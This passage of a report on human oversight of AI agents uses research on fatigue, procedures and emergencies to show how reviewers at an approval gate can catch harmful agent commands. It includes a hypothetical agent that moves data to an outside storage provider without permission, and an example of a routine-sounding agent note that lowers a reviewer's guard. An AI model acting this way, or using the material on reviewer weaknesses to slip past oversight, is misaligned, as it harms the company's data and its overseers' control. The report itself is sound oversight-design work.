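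All of this is a simulation, with no human reviewers and no measurement of real fatigue, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed formula. The only reviewers that made their own judgments were three AI-generated personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Turan used them only to test whether they agreed on which actions were risky. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

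The percentages probably also exaggerate the danger. Of the 83 "dangerous" actions, 52 were labeled as needing human review before the agent went ahead, and a careful reviewer might well have approved some of them. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effect. When Turan left tiredness out and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Once the reviewer could tire, escalating everything let more dangerous actions through. A company that sets its escalation threshold without considering how many requests each engineer gets may therefore set it in the wrong place.

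The booking company's 1,000 commands a month come to about 50 per working day. According to the formula, one engineer who reviewed all 50 would miss 13 per cent of the dangerous ones on average, and half of any that came at the very end. Two engineers reviewing 25 each would miss none. Splitting the work this way would be a cheap improvement and would not require a guard. But the capacity of 25 is an assumption, and the formula has no term for rest, so the company cannot use it to work out how long a break the engineers need.

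Anthropic's 2026 study with planted commands measured real people, and their results were much worse than the formula's:

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Turan's formula, capacity 25 | Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 100% | about 17% |
| After 50 or more requests | 50% or less | about 5% |

The testers got worse as requests mounted up, which supports the general pattern in the model. But even at the start, they performed worse than the formula's exhausted reviewer does at the end. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. If fresh engineers performed anything like these testers, two of them dividing the work would still miss most dangerous commands.

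The testers may have done worse because a long run of harmless requests got them used to approving, rather than because they were tired. A break should help a tired engineer, but it would probably do little for one who has come to expect harmless requests. A company could find out which problem it has by planting one simulated dangerous command at the end of a long run of requests and another just after a break.

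## What happens when the situation is new

A company can only plant dangers it has already thought of, so planted commands cannot show how an engineer would handle a request nobody expected. Defenders of judgment tend to cite such requests as support for their view, because no one can write a procedure for something they did not foresee. But experience also comes from earlier cases, so an engineer who has never seen anything similar may have little more to go on than the rulebook.

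### Three degrees of novelty

Some situations are much newer than others, and people who argue about novelty often have different degrees of it in mind:

| Degree of novelty | In other work | At the approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| A known event in an odd form | Airline pilots meet a stall they did not know was coming | The agent asks to "resize" a volume, which on this platform erases it |
| Several known events at once | A nuclear plant loses its cooling water while a valve is leaking | The disk fills up on a night when the backup service has also failed |
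| An event nobody present foresaw | A kitchen fire climbs the outside of a tower block | The agent has opened an account with another storage company and is moving the bookings there |

An event can also be new to everyone on a shift but familiar to someone else, sometimes in the same organisation. The six chiefs at the pumping-station fire had never seen anything like it, but the consultants they called in had.

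### Known emergencies at unexpected moments

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators. Regulators require standardised scenarios for the official checks, so pilots usually know roughly what to expect. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested whether this practice helps when the same emergency comes as a surprise.

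In one study, 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies that every airline pilot has to train for: a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both as presented in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot.

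The stall procedure was equally correct in both cases, but the pilots lacked practice in recognising when they needed it, because in training they had always known from the timetable. The Patriot crews' drills had the same weakness. Eighteen pilots is a small group, but there is some separate evidence that training on varied, unpredictable scenarios helps pilots cope better with unexpected ones in the simulator.

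In a situation this new, a procedure can still contain the whole answer, but the expert has to see that it applies. The procedure's wording can make this easier. An engineer who has learned to be careful with the word "delete" may approve a "resize" that also destroys data. A rule about any command that would make the company's data unrecoverable would cover both, although the engineer would have to work out what the command does.

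### Several faults at once in a nuclear control room

Rote rule-following probably has its best chance of working in a nuclear power plant. When an emergency shuts down the reactor, the operators must follow written procedures step by step. The steps specify which readings to check, how to interpret them and what to do next. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined whether operators need to do more than follow the steps as written.

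Up to 11 crews at each of two plants, usually four or five people per crew, faced two emergencies in their training simulators, which gave 38 cases in all. The researchers videotaped the crews and looked for things they did that no step had told them to do. One emergency was a leak from the reactor's cooling system into a neighbouring system. The other was a loss of the water that carries heat away from the reactor, complicated by a leaking relief valve. Each plant used its own variant:

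| Emergency | What the procedures offered | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| Leak into a neighbouring system | A step telling crews to find and isolate the leak, without explaining how | Most searched for it, using plant diagrams and alarm printouts |
| The same leak, spreading into a second system | A procedure for such leaks that crews could not always reach by following the steps, and that did not cover the second system | Most tried to trace both leaks, and some found a quicker route through the procedures |
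| Loss of cooling water, never restored | A note allowing crews to start a safety system if conditions "degraded" | Most did not realise the choice was theirs, and the majority waited for a more explicit threshold |
| Loss of cooling water, then restored | Steps that would have undone the repair | Most recognised that these steps did not fit and skipped them |

The crews had to reason about the plant partly because some steps set a goal and left the method to them. Each procedure also led only to certain others, so a crew could follow every step correctly and still go round in a loop. And one problem could hide another. The crew's efforts to restore cooling changed the readings in ways that resembled a leak, so they had to judge how much of the change came from their own actions and how much pointed to the valve.

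This reasoning takes attention that operators also need for following the procedures. Roth and colleagues describe an earlier, smaller exercise in which crews of training instructors did most of this reasoning when the steps left them time. A computer simulation of an operator's thinking, which the procedures did not restrict in the same way, detected disturbances sooner than the crews did and followed up their implications more thoroughly.

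The study is strong evidence that following procedures by rote is not enough, because every crew had detailed procedures and these still left gaps. It cannot show how common such gaps are, since the researchers designed the emergencies to be demanding. No crew worked without procedures, so the study does not support the idea that good operators could do without them. Roth and colleagues conclude that the procedures have greatly reduced the need for operators to diagnose faults but have not removed it. Most crews in the leak scenarios seem to have agreed, because they kept working through the steps while they looked for the leak.

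The third row of the table shows the biggest problem with trying to fix a procedure by adding an exception. The note allowed crews to use their judgment, but most did not notice. Few of those who faced the choice showed signs of weighing the safety system's ability to counter the leak against the risk that it would delay the return of cooling. At an approval gate, an instruction such as "Use your discretion if the request looks unusual" could easily have as little effect, unless the company has made its engineers practise using it.

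### The foreman's fire at Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote places, landed at Mann Gulch in Montana. The spotters on their plane expected them to have the fire under control by ten the next morning. Less than two hours after the landing, the fire had killed or fatally burned 13 people, including a forest ranger who had joined the crew. Weick (1993) analyses the disaster in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, drawing on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

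The foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading the crew down the gulch towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed in front of them and was only 200 yards away. He turned the crew round and led them up a very steep slope through grass two and a half feet tall. Flames 30 feet high soon followed at about seven miles an hour, gaining on them. Dodge shouted at the crew to drop their tools. Then he set light to the grass ahead and told everyone to lie down on the burned ground, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn.

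None of the smokejumpers joined their foreman, Dodge, in the ashes of the escape fire he had lit, and one thought he had "gone nuts". Dodge lay down in the ashes and survived. Two of the men who ran for the ridge got through a crevice in the rock unburned.

Dodge's fire is one of the best examples of an expert inventing a solution when no procedure fits, but it saved only Dodge. Weick explains this partly by what the crew expected. They thought they would have the wildfire surrounded by morning, and for a long time they could fit what they saw to that expectation. Dodge, the foreman, had stopped to eat supper and one of the crew was taking photographs, so the wildfire did not seem serious. Only Dodge had seen it cross the gulch, so the crew did not know why they had turned away from the river.

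The crew's organisation had also broken down. Dodge had been away scouting, and the second in command, who normally walked at the back and made sure everyone understood the orders, had been leading from the front. The line had stretched out, the noise was deafening, and the crew had no radio because the parachute carrying it had failed. The crew was told to drop their tools and then to walk into a fire. Weick thinks the first order made things worse, since firefighters without tools no longer had a job to do together.

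Some of this is guesswork. Maclean began collecting documents 27 years after the fire, when Dodge had long been dead, and could interview only the two other survivors. Researchers still start from Weick's account. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) does so in studying the deaths of 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. But nobody can check what the crew at Mann Gulch were thinking. A simpler explanation is that they could not hear Dodge properly and thought they could outrun the fire, as two of them did.

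On either explanation, Dodge needed other people to understand an unfamiliar idea within seconds. The lieutenant at the harness rescue rejected one plan because it would have been too hard to explain. After Mann Gulch, firefighters learned the escape fire as a standard tactic, so a foreman who used it could expect the crew to know what it was, even though the idea was no better than it had been in 1949. In an emergency, a procedure can let other people recognise what someone is doing, which even excellent judgment cannot do.

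Overseers of AI would face this problem whenever more than one person can act. Suppose the engineer gets a strange request and decides that taking the booking site offline is the safest response. A colleague who wakes to an alarm and sees only that the site is down may try to help by switching it back on while the agent is still running.

### "Stay put" at Grenfell Tower

In a British tower block, walls, floors and fire doors are supposed to confine a fire to the flat where it starts. Firefighters therefore usually advise people in the other flats to stay put. This is sensible advice for as long as the building does confine the fire. At Grenfell Tower in London, which had recently been covered in combustible cladding, it did not. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) gives the sequence for the night of 14 June 2017:

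| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00.54 | A resident reports a kitchen fire on the fourth floor |
| 01.09 | The fire breaks out of the flat into the cladding |
| 01.27 | The fire reaches the roof |
| 01.30 | A caller on the 22nd floor reports fire entering a flat |
| 01.50 | By now, 168 of the 297 people in the tower have escaped |
| 02.35 | The control room decides to tell callers to leave |
| 02.47 | The officer in command at the tower withdraws the "stay put" advice |

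The inquiry found that commanders should have decided to evacuate between 01.30 and 01.50. The advice to stay inside therefore remained in place for 57 to 77 minutes too long. Of the 129 people still inside at 01.50, 59 escaped and 70 died.

The first officer in command, Michael Dowden, had 14 years' experience but a fairly junior rank. Dowden could see how fast the fire was climbing, and raised the request from 15 fire engines to 25 in just over two minutes. Dowden later recalled having "felt helpless" by then. But the plan was still to fight the fire, rescue individual callers, and leave everyone else where they were. More experienced officers nearby did not suggest evacuation either.

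London Fire Brigade's written policy did allow for it. National guidance also required fire services to have contingency plans for evacuating a tower if a fire spread beyond the flat where it began, but the brigade had no such plan for Grenfell. It had never trained its commanders to recognise when a building needed evacuating or to organise an evacuation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that "stay put" had become "an article of faith" within the brigade. As with the note in the nuclear procedures, the exception was written down, but the people who had to use it had never practised doing so.

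The Grenfell fire was also more foreseeable than it must have seemed from the ground. Some of the brigade's senior officers knew of similar cladding fires in other countries. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, had spread rapidly between floors and killed six people. The Grenfell fire was new to the people who had to decide how to respond, largely because the brigade had not passed on what it knew.

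A useful rule did not have to describe this fire in detail, which no rule written in advance was likely to do. "Stay put" depends on the building confining the fire, and the emergency calls were signs that it was failing to. By 01.50 the control room had taken about 20 calls from people who were trapped or needed an operator to stay on the line, in flats from the third floor to the 23rd. There had been four such calls at Lakanal House. Dowden did not ask for these figures, and nobody passed them on. A rule that commanders must reconsider the advice when trapped people call from several floors would have worked even if nobody had thought about cladding.

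A procedure can probably help most in an unforeseen situation by stating the assumptions it depends on and the signs that they no longer hold. The people who write it may be unable to list everything that could go wrong, but they usually know what they are taking for granted. For example, if a company lets its engineers approve routine deletions because it has backups, the procedure could require them to stop whenever the latest backup check has failed, whatever the reason.

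Andrew Roe, who took command at 02.44, withdrew the advice three minutes later, although he had received no training in mass evacuation either. Being new to the scene does not seem enough to explain his decision, since two other officers had taken over at 01.50 and 01.58 and left the advice in place. By the time Roe arrived, the fire had spread around much more of the tower, and the control room staff had already changed their minds about the advice.

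The inquiry acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight and had heard no expert evidence on this point. Evacuation would also have been dangerous, because the building had a single staircase and no general alarm. The firefighters' union, the FBU (2020), devoted a chapter of its response to whether a mass evacuation was possible that night. The inquiry said firefighters could have knocked on doors while the stairs were still fairly clear, and thought this would probably have saved many more people, though not everyone.

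### Failing to adapt and adapting badly

In *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a dilemma common in cases like these. If people keep to a procedure that no longer fits the situation, others will blame them for being inflexible. If they depart from it without fully understanding the situation and that goes wrong, others will blame them for breaking the rules. Those who judge the decision already know how it turned out, which the people making it could not have known.

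The commanders at Grenfell failed in the first way. The nuclear study has an example of the second. Most crews at one plant were right to skip steps that no longer fitted, including an instruction to start a safety system. They reasoned that the readings were falling because of the cooling they had just restored. Two crews reasoned the same way but didn't realise that the valve was leaking, and at first they decided against starting a safety system that would have helped.

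Stricter compliance prevents some bad adaptations but leads more people to follow a procedure into trouble. Some invented figures show how the dilemma might look to a manager. Suppose a checklist fits 190 of 200 requests, and an engineer can tell whether it fits nine times out of ten:

| | Engineer follows the checklist | Engineer departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist fits (190 requests) | 171, correctly | 19, by mistake |
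| Checklist does not fit (10 requests) | 1, by mistake | 9, correctly |

Although the engineer is good, 19 of the 28 departures are mistakes. A manager who reviewed them would be inclined to ban departures altogether, but then the checklist would fail in all ten cases it doesn't fit. Allowing departures is worthwhile if following a checklist that doesn't fit does more than about twice as much harm (19 divided by 9) as departing from one that does. This assumes that what the engineer does instead will work, and it may not, as the ladder belt at the harness rescue shows.

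Dekker advises finding out where and why practice already differs from the written procedures, and helping people get better at judging when and how to adapt. In the example, an engineer who was right 19 times out of 20 would make about half as many mistaken departures. Dekker's advice makes more sense than simply asking people to be more flexible or more obedient, but it assumes that people can learn to tell when a procedure no longer fits.

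### Whether experts notice that a situation is new

Defenders of judgment can make the more modest claim that, although experts may not be able to solve every new problem, they will at least notice that it is new and slow down or ask for help. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a mark of genuine expertise.

There is good evidence for this. The fire captain in the hot, quiet room knew that something was wrong but not what it was, and most of the nuclear crews worked out that restoring the cooling could not fully explain their readings. The nuclear result is more informative because every crew in a scenario met the same faults, whether or not it coped, whereas accident reports and experts' favourite stories come from cases that somebody picked because of how they ended. In every scenario, at least one crew, or roughly 10 per cent, had difficulty finding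 the source of the problem and dealing with it. That is a respectable record on problems that researchers had deliberately made hard, but these were whole crews with detailed procedures in front of them, and an engineer alone at night would presumably do worse.

Grenfell is harder to fit to the claim. Dowden called for 25 engines, so he surely noticed that the fire was extraordinary. But he and the next commanders failed to see that the advice to residents depended on something that was no longer true. It is apparently much easier to notice that an event is strange than to work out which parts of the current plan it has undermined.

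Experts also seem to miss novelty when a familiar explanation accounts for most of what they see. The two nuclear crews had an ordinary reason for their falling readings, just as the crew of the Vincennes had reasons to think it faced an attacker. At Mann Gulch, the crew grew uneasy as the fire stopped behaving as expected, but people around them were acting as if nothing was wrong. An agent's note would make this worse at the approval gate, because every request would come with a familiar explanation. For example, "Moving bookings to temporary storage to free space" sounds routine, so a reviewer may not think to ask whose storage it is.

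*Decisions in the Dark* (Root, 2022), a master's thesis by a fire captain in Portland, Oregon, also reaches a mixed conclusion. Root compared Mann Gulch and the response to the 2001 World Trade Center attack with two disasters from 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the mine collapse at Copiapó, Chile. At Mann Gulch and the World Trade Center, responders' intuition sometimes helped and sometimes hindered them. Commanders at the World Trade Center also had to make decisions without complete information because it stayed within separate groups.

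Root recommends that leaders who face an unfamiliar problem bring in people from other fields, seat them with the commanders, and let them try new ideas and report failures openly. The pumping-station fire supports this, but four selected cases are weak evidence. The advice suits emergencies that last long enough for outsiders to arrive, such as the oil spill and the mine rescue, which went on for months. But Dodge had a few minutes, and the engineer with the full disk has ninety seconds.

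An engineer with so little time may be able to get more by refusing the deletion and pausing the agent. This would stop the site from taking bookings, which is expensive, but the company can restart the site the next morning. It may be unable to recover a deleted volume that turns out to have held the only copy of its customers' bookings.

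## How to divide oversight work between procedure and judgment

An overseer who refuses the deletion, pauses the agent and works out the rest later is following a rule for the first few seconds and using judgment after that. Whether this is a good division depends on how much harm a needless stop does compared with a failure to stop a harmful action, and a company can work that out long before an incident.

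### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action would do harm, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a needless stop. An overseer who allows the action pays M with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M. An overseer who stops it pays F only if it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Stopping is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M)

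If a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

Nobody can judge a 2 per cent risk in a few seconds. The engineer would have to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk after seeing perhaps two harmful commands a month. Mistakes this close to the 2 per cent threshold do little harm, because allowing and stopping the command are then almost equally good choices. Larger losses come from approving requests that seem safe but are well above the threshold. An engineer who is 90 per cent sure that a deletion is harmless will probably approve it, but a 10 per cent risk is five times the threshold. The expected loss from allowing the deletion is 5 (0.10 × 50), compared with 0.9 from stopping it.

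A company can avoid asking for such estimates by using its records to set a rule for a whole class of actions. The earlier invented month had 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 commands delete data on the live system, and 8 of those 100 are harmful.

| Policy | Cost of needless stops | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Pause everything | 990 | 0 | 990 |
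| Pause only deletions on the live system | 92 | 100 | 192 |

The average command carries a 1 per cent risk, which is below the threshold, so pausing every command is worse than having no gate. Deletions carry an 8 per cent risk and the other commands about 0.2 per cent. A script that pauses every live deletion is better than either option, and it leaves reviewers with a tenth of the requests, which matters if they tire as they do in Turan's model. The table also assumes that whoever examines a paused command reaches the right answer, which is optimistic unless the pause gives them enough time and better information than they had at the gate.

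The company can also lower M, the cost of a miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practice on running such agents, describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the recovery data. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have changed what the agent could do. If separate backups reduce M from 50 to 4, the threshold rises from 2 to 20 per cent, and the company can let many more deletions run without asking anyone.

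### When stopping does damage

The simple rule assumes that stopping a harmful action costs nothing. Sometimes the stop does damage either way. For example, halting an agent halfway through reorganising a database can leave the data unusable even if the agent was making a mistake. If D is the damage that the stop itself does, stopping costs D + (1 − p) × F, and the threshold becomes (F + D) / (F + M). With F at 1 and M at 50:

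| Damage done by the stop (D) | Stop when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 30 | 61% |
| 50 | Never |

Stopping an AI system is never worthwhile if it does as much damage as missing the problem would. Gaube and colleagues tried out their oversight template on systems including automated insulin delivery, where simply switching the machine off could endanger the patient. Automatic pausing would be a bad procedure for such a system. A better procedure identifies the points at which the system can stop safely and requires the overseer to halt it at the next one, or specifies who takes over before it stops.

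Judgment is probably more useful here too. People can often tell an unlikely event from one that is more likely than not, which is roughly what they have to do when the threshold is 22 or 61 per cent. They still need cues they have learned to read.

### The engineer's ninety seconds

At the booking company, the site goes offline if nobody frees disk space, whether or not the deletion would have done harm. The time offline therefore counts as D, and F is close to zero. PocketOS's outage lasted thirty hours, so we can set M at 30 hours. Refusing the deletion is worthwhile if p is greater than the hours offline divided by 30. At the 8 per cent risk in the invented month, the engineer should refuse as long as the site will be back within about 2.4 hours (0.08 × 30).

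A colleague who can enlarge the disk would probably need less time than that. If nobody could help for eight hours, the same calculation would favour allowing the deletion. But the calculation is based on the assumption that a bad deletion is no worse than a long outage. If the volume might hold the only copy of the customers' bookings, M is far larger, and the engineer should refuse the deletion even with an eight-hour wait.

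Working out what the agent is doing before deciding is not realistic. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. So the company should script the first ninety seconds:

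1. Refuse the deletion and pause the agent, using one button that also suspends its credentials.
2. Delete the reserve file, a large dummy file that the company keeps on the disk for this purpose.
3. If the disk is still filling, switch the site to read-only mode so that it doesn't save half a booking.
4. Save the agent's log and call the database's owner.

The reserve file helps the engineer more than extra skill would, because it could give them an hour instead of ninety seconds, so that pausing would do little harm. The gate should also treat silence as a refusal, since the engineer may not have read the request yet. It must also be able to block the command. Jarmak contrasts an effective gate with an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the system from carrying out the action. A company can test which one it has by rejecting a harmless command and checking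 whether it still runs.

After that, the engineer needs judgment to work out what the volume is, why the disk filled up, whether the agent misunderstood its task and whether it can safely continue. A process rule can still help by listing the facts everyone must check first.

One of the scientists whom Passi and Singh observed used a check of this sort in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground and when in the air. The scientist first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong and the later results were not worth reading. Anyone could learn to make that check, but it would miss labels that had shifted by one video frame, because the plot would still look plausible. Finding that error takes someone who knows that two of the programming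 languages involved start counting from different numbers.

### Instructions for novices and experts

The first steps should be the same for everyone, since they cost experts very little and the company cannot easily tell a fast expert from an inattentive engineer. The instructions can differ more once the agent has stopped:

| | New engineer | Engineer with a good record on deletions |
|---|---|---|
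| When to pause | On any listed sign, or if worried | The same |
| Diagnosis | Collects named facts and passes them to the database's owner | Chooses what to investigate |
| Resuming | Only with the owner's agreement | Allowed after confirming the volume's owner and a working backup |
| Departing from the script | Only to be more cautious | Also allowed to skip a pause that would do damage |
| Form of the instructions | Steps with short explanations | The checks alone |

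Anyone may stop the agent, but fewer people may restart it. When a pause causes little disruption, stopping the agent is worthwhile even if the person is right only 2 per cent of the time. Newly qualified nurses at the Mayo Clinic were right in about two-thirds of their alarms, well above that threshold. Letting the agent delete something requires much more confidence, so experienced people should get extra freedom mostly in deciding when to restart it.

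Experts and novices could also see different screens. Passi and Singh suggest that experts doing high-stakes work probably need a detailed record of the agent's actions, while novices may need automated alerts and simpler summaries. This is sensible, but their fieldwork did not compare the two arrangements. Novices who see only summaries may also take longer to become experts, so they should at least have access to the full record when the shift is quiet.

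The engineer's record with one kind of action should count only for that kind. Jarmak proposes something similar for agents, whose authority would widen one step at a time within a class of actions. Success in one class would not widen an agent's authority in another, and some actions would always need approval.

### Rules for departing from a procedure

British fire services let commanders depart from standard procedures under written conditions, a practice they call operational discretion. Commanders may use it to save life, to take decisive action that stops an incident escalating, or when doing nothing may lead other people to put themselves in danger. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* (Butler, Bowers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether commanders use it as intended.

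Forty-three experienced commanders each handled two simulated incidents, which lasted about half an hour apiece. Only one incident met the conditions for discretion. In that one, five children had fallen down a deep sinkhole in a remote place. The other was a contained fire in a high-rise flat with nobody in danger.

| Where the commander used discretion | Commanders |
|---|---|
| Only at the sinkhole, as the guidance intends | 5 |
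| Only at the flat fire | 18 |
| At both | 5 |
| At neither | 15 |

At a routine fire, 23 of the 43 commanders departed from the procedure without a good reason, but only 10 did so at the sinkhole, where children's lives were at risk. Butler and colleagues suspect that stress explains part of this. Blood tests and the commanders' own ratings suggested that the sinkhole was more stressful, and laboratory studies find that people under stress rely more on rules and habits. That could explain why they held back at the sinkhole, but not why so many took shortcuts at the fire.

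Some of those who followed the procedure at the sinkhole may also have been right. One departure that counted as discretion was sending a firefighter down on equipment that could lower people but not raise them, which a sensible commander might decline to do even with permission. The shortcuts at the flat fire, such as sending in a single crew without the second crew that should have protected its way out, are harder to defend.

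The study had only two scenarios, so it cannot show how often commanders misuse discretion in general. But both sides of Dekker's dilemma appeared in the same group of experienced people, which is a reason not to assume that written permission to depart from a procedure will lead people to depart from it in the right places.

A rule for departing from the approval gate's procedure should first specify who may do so. Any engineer should be allowed to be more cautious than the procedure requires. Only the database's owner, or an engineer with a track record with that kind of action, should be allowed to be less cautious, and they should get a second person's agreement if someone can answer in time.

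The rule also has to name signs that people can see. *Decision-making*, guidance from the National Fire Chiefs Council for British fire services, allows professional judgment where no procedure covers the situation, or where following one "may have a negative outcome". Almost any procedure may have a negative outcome, so the second condition would not help engineers much in deciding when to depart from one. Better signs for the booking company would be a customer's payment that a pause would cut off halfway, a failure in the latest backup check, or platform records that contradict the agent's note. Engineers would then need to practise acting on those signs. The nuclear crews and the commanders at Grenfell had not had similar practice.

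Finally, anyone who departs from procedure should leave a record. The NFCC asks commanders to log critical decisions, including decisions to do nothing, with reasons based on what they knew at the time. At the gate, one line would be enough: "Allowing deletion. No writes for 40 days, restore tested yesterday. Expect disk use to drop to 60 per cent." If disk use doesn't drop, the engineer knows something is wrong. The note also protects the engineer from a manager who judges the decision in hindsight.

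The company should also review a sample of the cases in which engineers followed the procedure. Otherwise it will learn about every bad departure from the procedure but not how often following it was a mistake.

### A short check on goals and consequences

The line about disk use makes the engineer state an expectation before acting. *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* (Cohen-Hatton and Honey, 2015) reports three experiments on a similar habit. Helmet-camera footage from 33 real incidents had shown that British fire commanders tended to go straight from assessing a situation to giving orders, as Klein's model would predict. The experiments tested whether an hour's training could get commanders to form an explicit plan more often.

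Half the commanders received standard training. The others learned to ask themselves three questions before acting:

- Why am I doing this?
- What do I expect to happen?
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents, and the researchers coded the recordings for assessing, planning and acting. They also counted how often commanders anticipated what would happen next, and timed their responses to unexpected events. The table gives the averages for standard training first and the three questions second:

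| Setting | Commanders | Times they anticipated events | Seconds to respond to the unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.0 and 11.8 | 5.7 and 4.5 |
| Training ground | 10 | 3.2 and 4.8 | 2.6 and 1.8 |
| Real fire in an empty building | 24 | 0.9 and 4.9 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

Commanders with standard training usually went straight from assessing to acting. Those who had learned the questions planned first about as often as they went straight to acting, and in virtual reality they planned first more often than not. The differences in response time could all have been due to chance. But at the real fire, the commanders who had learned the questions took over a second longer on average, and with only 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small delay.

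Cohen-Hatton and Honey say they have no evidence that the commanders made better decisions or that the crews understood them any better. The coding relied largely on what commanders said, and the training had told one group to talk about goals and expectations. In the virtual-reality experiment, the incidents came within an hour of the training, so the habit may fade over time. NFCC's guidance nevertheless includes the three questions as "decision controls", for commanders to use before acting if possible and otherwise as soon as they can afterwards.

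The third question, about risks and benefits, is the closest to the stopping rule, and commanders used it least. In virtual reality, those trained in the questions mentioned goals about 16 times, expected results about 9 times and risks against benefits about twice. This is another reason for a company to weigh the risks and benefits in advance and leave the engineer with the first two questions. Of those two, "What do I expect to see if this works?" is more useful at the gate, because the engineer may discover that the answer was wrong while there is still time to act.

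### Practising surprises and working without the agent

In a Dutch simulator study, Annemarie Landman and her colleagues had 20 airline pilots practise handling engine and rudder failures in an aircraft type most of them hardly knew. Half knew which failure to expect and practised it in the same form each time. The others faced the failures in mixed order, with varying details and less warning.

The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice. But in a surprise test that combined engine and rudder trouble, they understood the problem better and used throttle and airspeed more effectively (PsyPost, 2018). A training manager who judged the two courses by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the less effective one.

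In a separate test with a faulty airspeed reading, which neither group had practised, the two groups performed about equally well. Unpredictable practice therefore seems to have taught the pilots when to use what they had learned, without making them better at handling surprises in general. The study had ten pilots in each group and tested them on the same day they practised, so it is too limited to support broader conclusions.

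This suggests that overseers should vary the planted commands. If every exercise uses a deletion with a suspicious name, engineers will learn to spot suspicious names. Some exercises should use an unfamiliar command that destroys data, and some should combine two small faults. Some should use alarming but harmless requests, so that engineers can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

A premortem can help people invent these exercises. Before the company gives an agent new powers, the people involved imagine that six months have passed and the agent has done serious damage. Each person writes down how it happened, and then they compare lists. People voice doubts more easily when their task is to explain a failure than when everyone is waiting to launch. The army staff at Fort Leavenworth liked the exercise, but that doesn't show that it prevented any mistakes. It also takes far too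 long for an emergency, so the time to use it is when writing the procedure and the drills.

Pausing the agent causes little disruption only if people can do its work while it is off. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to leave people with the tasks that were hardest to automate, and the EDPS briefing uses this argument to question whether overseers can take over at short notice. If nobody at the booking company has freed disk space by hand for a year, D could grow from one hour to five without anyone noticing.

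The company could switch the agent off for one ordinary shift every few months and time how long the team takes to get the service stable. The team would probably discover problems, such as that only the agent has a working password for the log server. The company could then let the agent only suggest actions at first, and restore its other powers once the engineers have compared its suggestions with their own decisions. The case for such drills rests mostly on experience with other automated work, such as flying, and no one knows how often people who oversee AI agents need to repeat them.

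### What deployers should provide

An engineer cannot supply most of this alone. Passi and Singh, like Green, object that users are blamed for failures they could not prevent. They want the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them to share the responsibility. The EDPS briefing of September 2025 gives official guidance on similar questions, but it covers automated decisions in general and contains little about agents that run commands.

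| | Passi and Singh on agents | EDPS on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Specify who may halt the agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or escalate | Let overseers override without fearing the consequences |
| Time | Count oversight as part of the job, with its own time and staff | Give enough time for the type of decision |
| When to step in | Design cues that reveal a failure while someone can still act | Give clear protocols on when to intervene |
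| Information | Select what suits the user and the task | Show confidence scores and a clear rationale |

People overseeing an AI system may be allowed to use their judgment but lack the time, guidance or support to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives an example from Poland, where employment offices used a system from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the system, but they had too much work and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

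The EDPS differs somewhat from Passi and Singh on explanations. It wants systems to give a rationale for their decisions, though it also cites a study of 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Passi and Singh think an agent's own account of its reasoning is often incomplete or wrong, and a poor substitute for a record of what it did. Yet they propose letting users click on part of an output to see the agent's steps and reasoning, which would show users some of that account. At the approval gate, it is safer to show facts from the platform, such as the time of the last write, above anything the agent wrote.

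Passi and Singh also tell deployers to secure access to logs and the right to an independent review before adopting an agent, and to define in advance what counts as an incident. Their definition would include cases where the result looks right but the method was wrong. In the fly laboratory, an agent used one fly's speed instead of averaging the speeds of all the flies, and its answer fell within the accepted range by luck. A booking company that investigates only lost data would miss a similar error, such as an agent deleting the right volume without checking what it was.

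This advice is more specific about agents than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but it is based on observation of one laboratory's work and on interviews. That laboratory's team mostly examined the agents' work after each run, so the fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about decisions made in ninety seconds.

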